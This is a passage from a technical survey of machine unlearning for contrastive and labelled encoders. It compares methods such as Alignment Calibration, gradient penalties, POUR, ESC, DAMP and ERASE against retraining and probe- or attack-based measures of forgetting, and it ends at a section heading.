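In *Where Did Your Model Learn That?* (2024), removing the training images with the highest estimated influence improved later classification with SimCLR, and also with BYOL and Barlow Twins, which train without negative pairs. A classifier trained with labels became worse, as one would expect. The paper links the improvement to unusual backgrounds in the influential images. If that is right, an encoder retrained without certain records can be better than the original, and an unlearned encoder that exactly preserves the original accuracy would then not match the retrained one.

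### How Alignment Calibration changes the loss

Alignment Calibration is the method that Wang and colleagues designed for contrastive encoders. It relies on the fact that InfoNCE has two parts. The logarithm of a fraction is the logarithm of its top minus that of its bottom, so the loss on the retain set can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim r^{+}}\big[s(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}\big[e^{s(x,y)}\big]$$

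The similarity s is now the cosine divided by the temperature. The symbol r⁺ stands for pairs of views of the same retained image, r for the retain set, and d for the whole training set. The first part pulls the views of an image together, and the second spreads different images apart.

Original training applied both parts to the forgotten images too. Fine-tuning drops both parts for those images, and gradient ascent reverses both. Alignment Calibration reverses the first part, keeps the second and adds a new one:

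$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim u^{\times}}\big[s(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim u^{+}}\big[s(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim u}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}\big[e^{s(x,y)}\big]$$

Here u is the forget set, u⁺ denotes pairs of views of the same forgotten image, and u^× denotes pairs of different forgotten images. The β term, positive alignment calibration, pushes the two views of a forgotten image apart. The γ term, the performance-preserving term, keeps forgotten images spread out among all the others. Wang and colleagues added it because pushing views apart could otherwise damage the encoder's accuracy.

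The term with α, negative alignment calibration, makes different forgotten images more similar to each other. Its main purpose is to produce a change that the people who asked for deletion can see in the embeddings. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\text{size of the forget set}}{\text{size of the retain set}}$$

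With 4,500 images to forget and 40,500 to keep, ε is about 0.11.

The running example shows how this differs from gradient ascent. The table lists the strengths before they are multiplied by ε, with the view treated as part of a forgotten photograph. The partner is again counted among the compared images.

| Update | Partner at 0.9 | Negative at 0.1 | Negative at 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | Pull, 0.27 | Push, 0.15 | Push, 0.12 |
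| Gradient ascent | Push, 0.27 | Pull, 0.15 | Pull, 0.12 |
| Alignment Calibration, α = 0 and β = γ = 1 | Push, 1.73 | Push, 0.15 | Push, 0.12 |
| Alignment Calibration, α = β = γ = 1, both negatives also forgotten | Push, 1.73 | Pull, 0.35 | Pull, 0.38 |

The push away from the partner is 1.73, with 1 from the β term and 0.73 from the γ term. Unlike the push in gradient ascent, it weakens as the views move apart, because the partner's share falls. But it never drops below β, so the formula has no natural stopping point either. The developer controls the amount of forgetting through β, the learning rate and the number of passes.

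Two features of the loss don't follow from the aim of imitating a retrained encoder. The spreading term for retained images draws its comparisons from the whole training set, so the forgotten images still act as negatives during the update, which they would never do in retraining. The α term is designed to create a pattern among the forgotten images that retraining doesn't produce.

### The forgetting score

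To measure the effect on forgotten images, Wang and colleagues adapted the memorisation score into a forgetting score. It is the average cosine similarity between two views of a forgotten image before unlearning, minus the same average afterwards:

$$\text{FS} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(f(x'), f(x''))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(f_u(x'), f_u(x''))\big]$$

The score is how much unlearning lowers the average similarity between the embeddings of x′ and x″, two views of the same image. The encoder is f before unlearning and f_u after it. If the average falls from 0.90 to 0.87, the score is 0.03. Each similarity compares two embeddings from the same encoder, so the score works even when a retrained encoder arranges its embedding space differently.

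The target is the retrained encoder's score, so a higher score isn't necessarily better. For a MoCo encoder trained on CIFAR-10, retraining without a random tenth of the images gave a score of only 0.0266, and retraining without half gave 0.0604.

The score varies widely between images. In one retraining of MoCo, it had a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.081, so the views of many forgotten images must have become more similar after retraining. Matching the average is therefore weak evidence that a method treats any particular image as retraining would.

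The score also doesn't distinguish forgetting from a general change in the encoder. Fine-tuning scored 0.0393 when the forget set was a tenth of the data and 0.0423 when it was half, while the retrained encoder's score more than doubled. This may be because a short round of further training makes the views of all images somewhat less alike, whichever images the owner wants to remove.

### How close Alignment Calibration comes to retraining

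Wang and colleagues tested the methods on MoCo and SimCLR encoders trained without labels on CIFAR-10. They compared each unlearned encoder with a retrained one on five percentages. Three are the accuracies of a linear probe on retained, forgotten and test images. The other two are the shares of forgotten images that each of two membership inference attacks classifies as non-training data. One attack compares ten views of each image, and the other uses the probe's confidence. The average gap is the mean absolute difference from the retrained encoder across the five percentages.

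These are the results after the removal of a random tenth of the images, averaged over five trials. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Average gap, MoCo | Average gap, SimCLR | Forgetting score, MoCo | Minutes, MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 0.0266 | 109.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.74 | 2.49 | 0.0393 | 1.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.57 | 3.71 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| NegGrad | 1.53 | 2.89 | 0.0205 | 1.7 |
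| ℓ1-sparsity | 1.39 | 2.00 | 0.0216 | 1.4 |
| Alignment Calibration | 0.92 | 1.65 | 0.0259 | 1.9 |

Alignment Calibration came closest to retraining on both encoders, and its forgetting score nearly matched. For SimCLR the update took 3 minutes.

The gaps are small, but the original encoder was already close to the retrained one. Gradient ascent had a forgetting score of 0.0005, meaning it left the similarity between views almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues had searched only very small learning rates for it, probably because larger ones would have ruined the encoder. Its gap of 2.57 points is therefore roughly what an owner would get by doing nothing. Compared with that baseline, Alignment Calibration closed a little under two thirds of the gap for MoCo.

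The view-based attack's results span a similarly narrow range. It classified 49.7% of the forgotten images as non-training data on the retrained MoCo encoder, which had never trained on them, so a perfect attack would have scored 100%. The figure for the nearly unchanged encoder was 45.0%, so retraining changed it by about five points.

Much of Alignment Calibration's lead comes from the attack on the probe's confidence. For SimCLR, ℓ1-sparsity averaged 0.44 points from retraining on the other four measures, and Alignment Calibration averaged 0.62. No method came close to retraining on the confidence attack, where Alignment Calibration was 5.75 points away and ℓ1-sparsity was 8.26.

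On CIFAR-100, with a tenth of the images removed, Alignment Calibration's average gaps were larger, at 2.49 points for MoCo and 2.63 for SimCLR. NegGrad had the next smallest gaps, at 3.12 and 2.89. When Wang and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-10 from SimCLR, Alignment Calibration had a gap of 4.16 points, modestly better than the 4.77 for plain fine-tuning, which uses a simpler loss.

The team also removed the calibration terms one at a time, using MoCo and a tenth of CIFAR-10.

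| Terms in the loss | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Positive and negative calibration | 0.92 |
| Positive calibration only | 1.25 |
| Negative calibration only | 1.95 |
| Neither | 2.70 |

Pushing the views apart thus matters most. The benefit from negative calibration is more surprising, because it was mainly meant to make the change visible. However, in the related test that varied α, Wang and colleagues kept γ equal to α, so they did not separate the effect of making forgotten images more alike from the effect of spreading them among the others. Without either calibration term, the result was worse than plain fine-tuning.

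β is hard to choose in practice. Wang and colleagues searched values from 0 to 20, and with the other weights at 1, the forgetting score matched that of the retrained encoder when β was between about 12 and 16. Choosing β this way requires the retrained encoder's score, but an owner who already has a retrained encoder doesn't need to unlearn. The method would be more convincing if settings chosen on one small forget set worked for other deletions without adjustment. The competing methods also had their settings tuned, so this problem affects the practical value of the results more than the ranking.

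The reported gaps are also measured from an average over retrained encoders. Without knowing how much those encoders differ from one another, we can't tell whether a gap of 0.92 is larger than chance would produce.

### Removing captioned photographs from CLIP

The differences were much larger for CLIP. Wang and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on MS-COCO, which has about 118,000 photographs with at least five captions each, and removed a random tenth of the image–caption pairs. The table gives the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three trials.

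| Model | Retained pairs | Forgotten pairs | Average gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.09 | 62.08 | 6.31 |
| Retrained | 62.47 | 49.84 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.67 | 54.75 | 4.35 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.96 | 62.03 | 6.35 |
| NegGrad | 58.57 | 49.19 | 2.28 |
| ℓ1-sparsity | 57.70 | 53.54 | 4.23 |
| Alignment Calibration | 60.75 | 51.23 | 1.56 |

Retraining lowered the similarity of the forgotten pairs by 12 points, so this model had learned a lot about particular pairs. A model trained on 400 million pairs may retain less about most of them. Gradient ascent again achieved nothing. NegGrad came closest to retraining on the forgotten pairs but weakened the retained ones by 3.5 points. Alignment Calibration produced almost nine tenths of the drop that retraining did and weakened the retained pairs by 1.3 points.

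These averages cover only correct pairs, and the α term acts on the incorrect ones. In a sample of six forgotten pairs, Alignment Calibration raised the similarity between images and the wrong captions by about 0.3 on average, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Retraining raised some of these similarities and lowered others, mostly by less than 0.2. By this measure, the unlearned model looked quite different from a retrained one. The increase could affect users' search results, since a search system ranks captions by these similarities. Wang and colleagues did not test search or zero-shot classification on this model.

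*Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) applies Alignment Calibration to whole concepts, such as dogs, to separate their images from the words for them.

### A gradient penalty on the encoder's outputs

Wang and Chen took a different approach in 2024. They wanted to make the encoder's outputs for forgotten images indistinguishable from its outputs for images outside the training data. Their loss has three parts:

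$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GP}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$$

The central part is the gradient penalty, L_GP, which they borrowed from a technique for stabilising image generators. To compute it, they blend a forgotten image with an outside image in random proportions. They then calculate how quickly the encoder's output changes as the pixels of the blend change, and penalise the encoder when this rate differs from one:

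$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\lVert \nabla_{z_i} D(z_i)\rVert - 1\big)^2$$

Here zᵢ is a blended image and D is the encoder, whose output numbers are summed before the calculation. An overfitted encoder may respond very differently to a training image and a similar new one, and the penalty discourages sharp changes between the two. The paper's description of the penalty is inconsistent, as its step-by-step listing for blended images omits the target of one and penalises any rate of change above zero.

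L_norm is the average length of the encoder's outputs for forgotten images. Wang and Chen treat these outputs as class scores and shorten them to make the encoder less "confident", although the numbers do not correspond to classes. L_train is the ordinary contrastive loss on the forgotten images, which they include to stop the encoder from collapsing.

That last choice conflicts with the aim of removing the data's influence, because the encoder keeps learning from the photographs it should forget during unlearning. A simplified version of the method drops L_norm and applies the gradient penalty directly to those photographs, so it needs no outside images. This helps an owner who no longer has the retain set, but the update then uses only the data to be removed.

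In the main experiment, Wang and Chen trained MoCo encoders on 10,000 images for 1,600 passes to make them overfit, then used ten passes to make the encoders forget 2,000 of the images. They ran a view-based membership inference attack before and after the unlearning.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack before | Attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 60% | 87% | 51% |
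| CIFAR-100 | 32% | 25% | 92% | 51% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 76% | 73% | 86% | 51% |

The attack's success rate fell to the level of guessing on all three datasets. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, it fell from 70% to 50% for both SimCLR and BYOL, and each encoder lost six points of accuracy.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows that the gradient penalty is what defeats the attack.

| Parts of the loss | Accuracy | Attack | Similarity of two views |
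|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70% | 87% | 0.92 |
| All three parts | 60% | 51% | 0.59 |
| Penalty and training loss | 62% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Penalty only | 55% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Norm and training loss | 57% | 94% | 0.92 |
| Norm only | 10% | 50% | Not a number |

Without the penalty, the attack was more successful than before unlearning. Training on the forgotten images raised accuracy from 55% to 62% when combined with the penalty, which confirms that the encoder was learning something useful from them. The norm term lowered accuracy slightly in the full loss and destroyed the encoder when used alone. Wang and Chen keep it because they think outputs for forgotten images should be less confident.

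A fall in the attack's accuracy to 50% is a real privacy gain if that attack is the main threat. But Wang and Chen did not compare their contrastive encoders with retrained ones, so there is no way to tell whether a similarity of 0.59 between views is right or far too low. Retraining lowered the similarity by about 0.03 for MoCo in the Alignment Calibration experiments, while the gradient penalty lowered it by 0.33 in Wang and Chen's encoders. Their encoders were much more overfitted, so a larger fall would be reasonable, but perhaps not one ten times as large.

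They did compare unlearning with retraining for labelled classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned classifier reached 63% accuracy and the one retrained without the deleted images reached 62%. On SVHN the figures were 88% and 85%, so the unlearned classifier may have kept some useful influence from the deleted images.

The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Wang and Chen varied the number of images to forget.

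| Images forgotten, out of 10,000 | Accuracy after | Attack after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 51% |
| 5,000 | 64% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 53% |

In the last row, the method has supposedly made the encoder forget its entire training set. An encoder retrained without those images would have only its random starting weights. Yet the unlearned encoder kept 67% accuracy, only three points below the original. It must still contain most of what it learned from the 10,000 images, even though an attacker can barely tell that they were in its training data.

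With the gradient penalty, accuracy also rose as the forget set grew, whereas retraining with less data normally makes an encoder worse, as it did for MoCo and SimCLR in the Alignment Calibration experiments. The length of the update seems to explain the rise. When Wang and Chen shortened the update for forgetting all 10,000 images, the encoder performed about as well as it had after forgetting 2,000. Even so, 60% accuracy would be remarkable for an encoder with no training data.

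### Speech encoders

Research on other self-supervised encoders has moved towards speech. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) tested class deletion on Wav2Vec2, a speech encoder trained with a contrastive loss, and on HuBERT, which learns by predicting hidden stretches of audio. Gradient ascent again performed badly, leaving more than 25% accuracy on the deleted class and reducing accuracy on the others to below 80%. The paper's method left under 1% on the deleted class and more than 91% on the rest. However, an encoder retrained without the deleted class might still score well above zero on it, so the method may remove more than retraining would.

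*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) deals with a request closer to record deletion, in which a person wants a speech recogniser to forget their voice. The recogniser has a HuBERT encoder and a decoder that produces text. Earlier studies had found that speaker information tends to appear in the early and middle layers, so the method attaches a small speaker classifier to the sixth layer. It first trains this classifier with the encoder frozen, which gives a speaker embedding separate from the words. It then changes the recogniser using one loss that removes the forgotten speakers from this embedding and another that keeps transcription accurate.

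The transcription loss uses only the retained speakers, so the recogniser has to transcribe the forgotten ones as it would strangers. This fits the retraining standard better than Wang and Chen's continued training on the forget set. The speaker loss is harder to reconcile with that standard. A retrained encoder could probably still tell the forgotten person's voice from other voices, because speaker embeddings often work for people outside the training data. Making that voice unrecognisable would then go further than retraining, and would answer a different request, that the system be unable to identify the person at all.

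## Removing a class from the embeddings themselves

If somebody asks a company to stop its system from identifying them, retraining the encoder without their photographs may not be enough. A face encoder learns from everyone's photographs how to tell faces apart, and it can do this for people it has never seen. *ESC* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a stricter goal called knowledge deletion, under which a class counts as forgotten only when nobody can train a new classifier to recognise it from the embeddings. The test is a linear probe trained on labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. Ideally, the probe recovers none of the forgotten class, even if it would recover some from a retrained encoder.

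The argument for making a class unrecognisable is that a person who asks to be removed doesn't care whether the system recognises them because of their own photographs or other people's. The argument against it is that nobody asked the company to remove those other photographs. For example, an encoder retrained without pictures of trucks still learns about wheels and windscreens from cars, so the company has to hide or damage some of that knowledge to make trucks unrecognisable.

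Removing a class from the embeddings is stricter than removing it from the classifier only in that no probe should be able to recover the class. An edit can achieve this while the class's training images still influence the encoder's weights and the embeddings of everything else. A person who wants their data to have no influence needs something closer to retraining.

### Neural collapse and projection

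The simplest way to remove a class from the embeddings is to find a direction that marks the class and delete it. In *POUR*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) choose this direction using neural collapse, a pattern that appears in classifiers trained on labelled data when training continues well after they classify every training image correctly. The embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The means are all the same distance from the centre of all the classes, and as far apart from each other as possible. Measured from that centre, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1) for C classes, which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The head's weight vector for each class also points in the same direction as the class's mean.

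The theory assumes labels, classes of equal size and an embedding with at least C − 1 dimensions, so it applies less directly to an encoder trained without labels. Luthra, Yang and Galanti proved that all images of a class share one point for an idealised encoder and a loss that uses labels. Real SimCLR embeddings may not have this property.

POUR's basic version, POUR-P, subtracts from every embedding z its component along the head's weight vector w for the forgotten class:

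$$z' = Pz, \qquad P = I - \frac{w w^{\top}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

If the encoder has no head, Le and colleagues use the average embedding of the forgotten images as w. This can remove more than intended, because that average may include a component that all classes share. In a small network trained with labels that Lee, Park and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the embeddings of any two classes had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Under neural collapse, that similarity would be about −0.11 after subtracting the common centre.

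### The three-class case

Suppose a classifier has three classes whose means are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The forgotten class is at (0, 1), and the two retained classes, A and B, are at (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). POUR-P deletes the vertical direction, which moves A to (0.87, 0), B to (−0.87, 0), and the forgotten class to the origin.

A and B are now directly opposite each other, as two classes would be in a fully collapsed classifier. Le and colleagues proved that, for any number of classes, the retained means are again equally spaced and as far apart as possible after the projection.

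But the forgotten class is now the only one at the origin, so a new linear head can identify it. Let x be the horizontal position. The head below scores A with x, B with −x, and the forgotten class with a constant bias of 0.4.

| Class of the image | Position x | Score for A | Score for B | Score for the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | **0.87** | −0.87 | 0.4 |
| B | −0.87 | −0.87 | **0.87** | 0.4 |
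| Forgotten | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.4** |

The head classifies all three correctly. The same approach works with more classes because the projection leaves every retained mean well away from the origin. A head without a bias would fail, since all its scores at the origin are zero.

A linear classifier that only has to separate forgotten images from the rest would fail too, even with a bias, because the forgotten class lies halfway between A and B and no single threshold on x separates it from both. *LEACE* (2023) shows that, in general, no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the embedding if and only if the classes it must distinguish all have the same mean. Here the forgotten images and the retained images both have their mean at the origin, but the three individual classes have different means, so a test for linear recovery has to include all the classes.

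### What POUR guarantees

This example does not contradict Le and colleagues' theorem, which does not cover new classifiers. They prove that, under neural collapse, the retained classes keep an optimal arrangement, the same as a retrained classifier's apart from rotation and scale, and that the forgotten class gathers at the origin, where a head for the retained classes gives every retained class the same score. They call this complete forgetting.

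When Khalil, Setayesh and Li retrained a classifier without trucks, it labelled 69% of trucks as automobiles, so retraining doesn't produce equal scores either. The theorem's match with retraining is therefore convincing only for the retained classes.

In a ResNet-18 trained with labels on CIFAR-10, POUR-P reduced the existing head's accuracy on the deleted class from 95% to zero. Accuracy on the other classes rose from 94.5% to 95.0%. These scores do not measure how much of the deleted class a new head could recover from the embeddings.

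POUR-P adds a calculation after the encoder and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. A second version, POUR-D, trains the encoder to produce the projected embeddings itself, using only the forgotten images. Le and colleagues compared the geometry of POUR-D's embeddings with the geometry of a retrained network's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For forgotten CIFAR-10 images, the original network scored 0.26, POUR-D scored 0.31, and fine-tuning on the retain set scored 0.63, although POUR-D had the harder task of working without retained images. On CIFAR-100, the original scored 0.60 and POUR-D scored 0.57, so by this measure POUR-D moved the embeddings slightly further from the retrained network's.

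Le and colleagues also tested POUR-P on CLIP, a contrastive encoder, by removing the direction of a class's text embedding from the image embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 94% to 14% on ImageNet's goldfish class and from 100% to 6% on bison. Across the five classes they tried removing, accuracy on the other classes changed by −0.1 to +2.8 percentage points. But removing this direction makes every image's similarity to the class's text embedding zero, so a large fall in accuracy on that class is almost inevitable. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a new classifier trained on the image embeddings could still recognize the class.

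### Removing more directions, or editing the weights

Deleting a single direction may miss information about a class that is spread over several. ESC uses singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of the forgotten images' embeddings they account for, then deletes the top fraction p. With p set to 1%, it would delete about five directions from an embedding of 512 numbers. Retained classes use some of the same directions, so a larger p forgets more but also damages those classes more. A trained version, ESC-T, learns which elements of each direction to delete.

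POUR-P and ESC both apply a projection after the encoder, so anyone with the encoder's weights can leave it out. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, avoid this by editing the weights, in a method called DAMP. At each layer they take the mean of the forgotten class and subtract whatever part a combination of the retained means can reproduce. They then change the next layer's weights so that it responds less to the remaining direction:

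$$W' = W\,(I - \alpha\, q q^{\top})$$

Here W is the next layer's weights, q is the direction scaled to length one, and α is between 0 and 1. DAMP uses a small α in early layers, whose features many classes share, and a larger α in later layers.

The subtraction protects retained classes, but it also limits what DAMP can remove. In the three-class case, the forgotten class's mean is exactly minus the sum of the other two, so the subtraction would leave nothing to delete. Hatami and colleagues measure their means from zero instead of from the common centre, which normally leaves something to delete. They tested DAMP on labelled networks and aimed for a result resembling retraining, which is a less demanding goal than zero recovery.

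*Selective Amnesia using Contrastive Subnet Erasure for Class Level Unlearning* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues) also edits the weights. It turns down individual channels that vary much more for the forgotten class than for similar classes, which approximates a projection when a few channels carry most of the class's information. "Contrastive" refers to this comparison between classes, not to contrastive training. The networks started from ImageNet pretraining.

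### Unlearning against a head built from class means

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, changed how the encoder and head learn during unlearning. Many methods for labelled classifiers train both parts to give wrong answers on forgotten images, and the easiest way to do that is to change the head. In the three-class case, training can change the head's weight vector for the forgotten class from (0, 1) to (0, −1). A forgotten image then scores −1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others, so it is misclassified even though its embedding hasn't moved. Gao and colleagues proved that, under neural collapse with fixed class means, the NegGrad loss leads to a reversed weight vector of this kind.

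They prevent this by replacing the head's weights with the class means, which they can recompute after each pass through the data:

$$W = [\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots, \mu_C]^{\top}$$

The vector μ_c is the mean embedding of class c. If the forgotten images stay in a tight cluster at (0, 1), the head's weight vector for them also stays at (0, 1), and the head still recognises them. The encoder has to move the embeddings to lower the unlearning loss.

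Gao and colleagues added this head to five existing unlearning methods. The table shows, in percent, how well a linear probe recovers one deleted CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 trained with labels.

| Unlearning method | Ordinary head | Head of class means |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for forgotten images | 92.5 | 85.7 |
| SalUn (random labels, changing only the most relevant weights) | 92.6 | 84.7 |
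| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| SCRUB (moves away from the original outputs on forgotten images) | 74.8 | 60.7 |
| UNSIR (damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest) | 85.3 | 31.2 |

The benefit depends heavily on the method. UNSIR improved by 54 points, while NegGrad+ became slightly worse. Probe accuracy on the retained classes stayed close to the original network's 94.0%, ranging from 91.6% to 94.3%.

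Gao and colleagues tested five methods on six combinations of dataset and number of deleted classes. Recovery was lower than from a retrained network in 19 of the 30 cases, although they describe it as consistently lower. It was lower in all ten cases that involved deleting one class from CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, but in only one of the five that involved deleting 20 classes from Tiny-ImageNet.

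The new head can also still recognise the deleted class, because it is built from that class's mean. It identified 81% of images from the deleted CIFAR-10 class after unlearning with random labels, and 13% after unlearning with UNSIR. An owner who wants the existing classifier to stop naming the class would have to delete the class's output as well.

These experiments all used encoders trained with labels. The method also needs labelled images to compute the class means, including those of the retained classes, and the owner of a contrastive encoder may not have such images.

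### Moving the forgotten class onto other classes

A projection can leave the forgotten class in its own region of the embedding space, where a new classifier can find it. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) instead moves each forgotten image into the cluster of a retained class. In the three-class case, about half the forgotten images would move to A and half to B. If the classes are the same size, each cluster then contains one forgotten image for every two retained ones. If a classifier can't tell the two kinds apart, it is most accurate when it always predicts the retained class, so it recovers none of the forgotten images.

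The ERASE method is meant for a company that keeps its encoder and head private and sends customers only embeddings. It edits each embedding in five steps before the company releases it, without changing the weights of the encoder or the head.

1. ERASE removes the part of every embedding that the head ignores. That part has no effect on the class scores, but a new classifier could use it to recognise the forgotten class.
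2. A gate checks the head's prediction. If the predicted class is one that the company has deleted, ERASE selects the embedding for moving.
3. ERASE picks a retained class at random as the target. It remembers the choice, so the same file always gets the same embedding, and a separate record links edited copies of one image.
4. ERASE moves the embedding to the target class using Gaussian optimal transport.
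5. ERASE pushes the embedding along the head's weight vector for the target until the head is almost certain of that class.

The random choice in the third step matters because a target that depends on the image can reveal its class. When Cai and colleagues used the head's scores to choose targets instead, a linear probe's average recovery rose from 0.05% to 17%.

The fourth step treats each class as a Gaussian, a cloud described by its centre and its spread in every direction. With P now standing for the projection in the first step, the new embedding is

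$$u = \theta_k + \Gamma\,(Pz - P\mu_c), \qquad \Gamma = \Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma^{1/2} R\, \Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

The vector μ_c is the mean of the forgotten class, and θ_k is the centre of the target class. The covariance matrices Σ and R describe the spread of the forgotten and target classes, respectively. The matrix Γ transforms one class's spread to match the other's.

In one dimension, Γ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose the forgotten class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the target has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Γ is then 2. An embedding at 1.1 is 0.1 above its class mean, so ERASE doubles that distance and adds it to the new mean, which gives 5.2. For Gaussian classes, this mapping gives the embeddings the target's location and shape with the smallest average squared movement. It also keeps different images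 apart, so customers can still use the differences between them.

Images of retained classes also go through the fifth step, with their own predicted class as the target. Otherwise the extra push would make the moved images distinguishable from the rest. When Cai and colleagues applied the step only to the moved images, a nonlinear probe could recover an entire forgotten class.

ERASE has to estimate the centre and shape of each target, because the company may no longer have the retained images. Before any request, the company stores the average of the class means and one overall covariance matrix. To estimate a target's centre, ERASE removes the forgotten classes from that average and then moves outwards in a direction based on the head's weights for the target. One of the two cases that justify this is neural collapse, where the weights and class means point the same way. ERASE sets the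 distance using the forgotten classes, whose means it knows. To estimate the shape, it averages the covariances of the forgotten classes and makes the result rounder.

The second version, ERASE-M, replaces these estimates with a mean and covariance that the company stores in advance for every class. For classes with enough images, the company stores a mixture of several Gaussians instead of one.

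### Why location and shape both have to match

Cai and colleagues proved a limit on how often any classifier, linear or not, can recognise the forgotten images sent to one target. For classes of equal size,

$$\text{recovery} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, T)}{\pi - 1 - \log \pi}$$

Q is the distribution of the moved embeddings, T is the distribution of the target class's own embeddings, and π is the share of the forgotten class that goes to this target. KL is the relative entropy, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

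Suppose there are 100 classes and the company deletes one, so π is 1/99. Each retained class receives one moved image for every 99 of its own. The best possible classifier predicts the forgotten class only where moved images outnumber the retained class's own, which requires the moved images to be very concentrated somewhere. The denominator in this case is 3.6.

If the moved embeddings have the right shape but are off centre by half a standard deviation in one dimension, the relative entropy is 0.125 and recovery is at most 3.5%. If they have the right centre but half the spread in that dimension, the relative entropy is 0.32 and the limit is 8.8%. These relative entropies add up over independent dimensions, and embeddings have many. With half the spread in twelve dimensions, the limit is above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything about recovery.

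A linear classifier might miss this second kind of error because the two centres agree, but a nonlinear one can detect that the moved images lie unusually close to the centre. *R-ESC* (2026) moves forgotten class means onto several retained ones at random, but it matches only their location, so nonlinear classifiers can still find the moved images.

The limit on recovery depends partly on the forgotten images being outnumbered. Someone who already suspects that a picture shows the deleted person has better odds than one in 100. Cai and colleagues set a second, harder test, in which a detector tries to separate forgotten images from retained ones. The detector's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random forgotten image above a random retained one, so guessing gives 50%. Spreading the forgotten images over many targets gives no protection against this detector, and only an exact match between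 the distributions of forgotten and retained images guarantees an AUC of 50%.

### Recovery from labelled, face and contrastive encoders

Cai and colleagues tested classification with seven combinations of encoder and dataset, deleting three different numbers of classes from each, which makes 21 settings.

| Encoder | How it was trained | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Class labels | CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet |
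| DGCNN | Class labels | ModelNet40 (3D shapes) |
| ArcFace ResNet-50, frozen | Labels for people's identities | VGGFace2-100 (faces) |
| CLIP, frozen | Contrastive training on captions | CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet |
| DINOv2, frozen | Without labels | Market-1501 (pedestrians) |

Six of the 21 settings used a contrastive encoder, and none used SimCLR or MoCo. The frozen encoders had linear heads trained on labels because ERASE needs a head for its gate.

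The next table gives the average recovery, in percent, over all 21 settings. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network. QLEACE extends LEACE by equalising the covariances as well as the means.

| Embeddings | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1 | 82.7 |
| LEACE | 22.8 | 71.0 |
| QLEACE | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| ERASE | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| ERASE-M | 0.04 | 0.1 |

LEACE fails mostly against the nonlinear probe, which its theory allows. The three-class case suggests an explanation for its 22.8% under a linear probe, which seems to contradict that theory. If LEACE removes only the distinction between forgotten and retained images, a head with an output for every class can still identify the forgotten class.

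For ERASE-M, even the nonlinear probe recovered an average of only 0.09% over 21 settings, so it cannot have recovered more than about 2% in any one of them, including those with CLIP. ERASE's average of 3.0% under the same probe could hide a much higher recovery on particular encoders.

POUR-P did badly on labelled networks. After Cai and colleagues used it to delete one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a linear probe recovered 75% of the class, compared with 7% after R-ESC and none after ERASE. On the ArcFace encoder, linear probes recovered almost nothing after POUR-P, ESC, R-ESC or ERASE. A linear head can find a class at the origin, but it does not always do so in practice. However, a detector succeeded against POUR-P, ESC and R-ESC when it was trained to separate forgotten images from real images of the class the head now assigned them to. The low recovery therefore overstated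 how much these three methods had removed.

The gap between methods was also large for networks trained with labels in two tasks using PASCAL VOC photographs, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and object detection (drawing boxes around objects). The table shows a new linear classifier's scores on five deleted classes, using the standard measure for each task, where 100 is perfect.

| Embeddings | Segmentation | Object detection |
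|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.6 | 63.4 |
| POUR-P | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| ESC | 11.4 | 50.8 |
| R-ESC | 9.8 | 55.1 |
| ERASE | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ERASE-M | 0.0 | 0.5 |

### Recognising a class and detecting it

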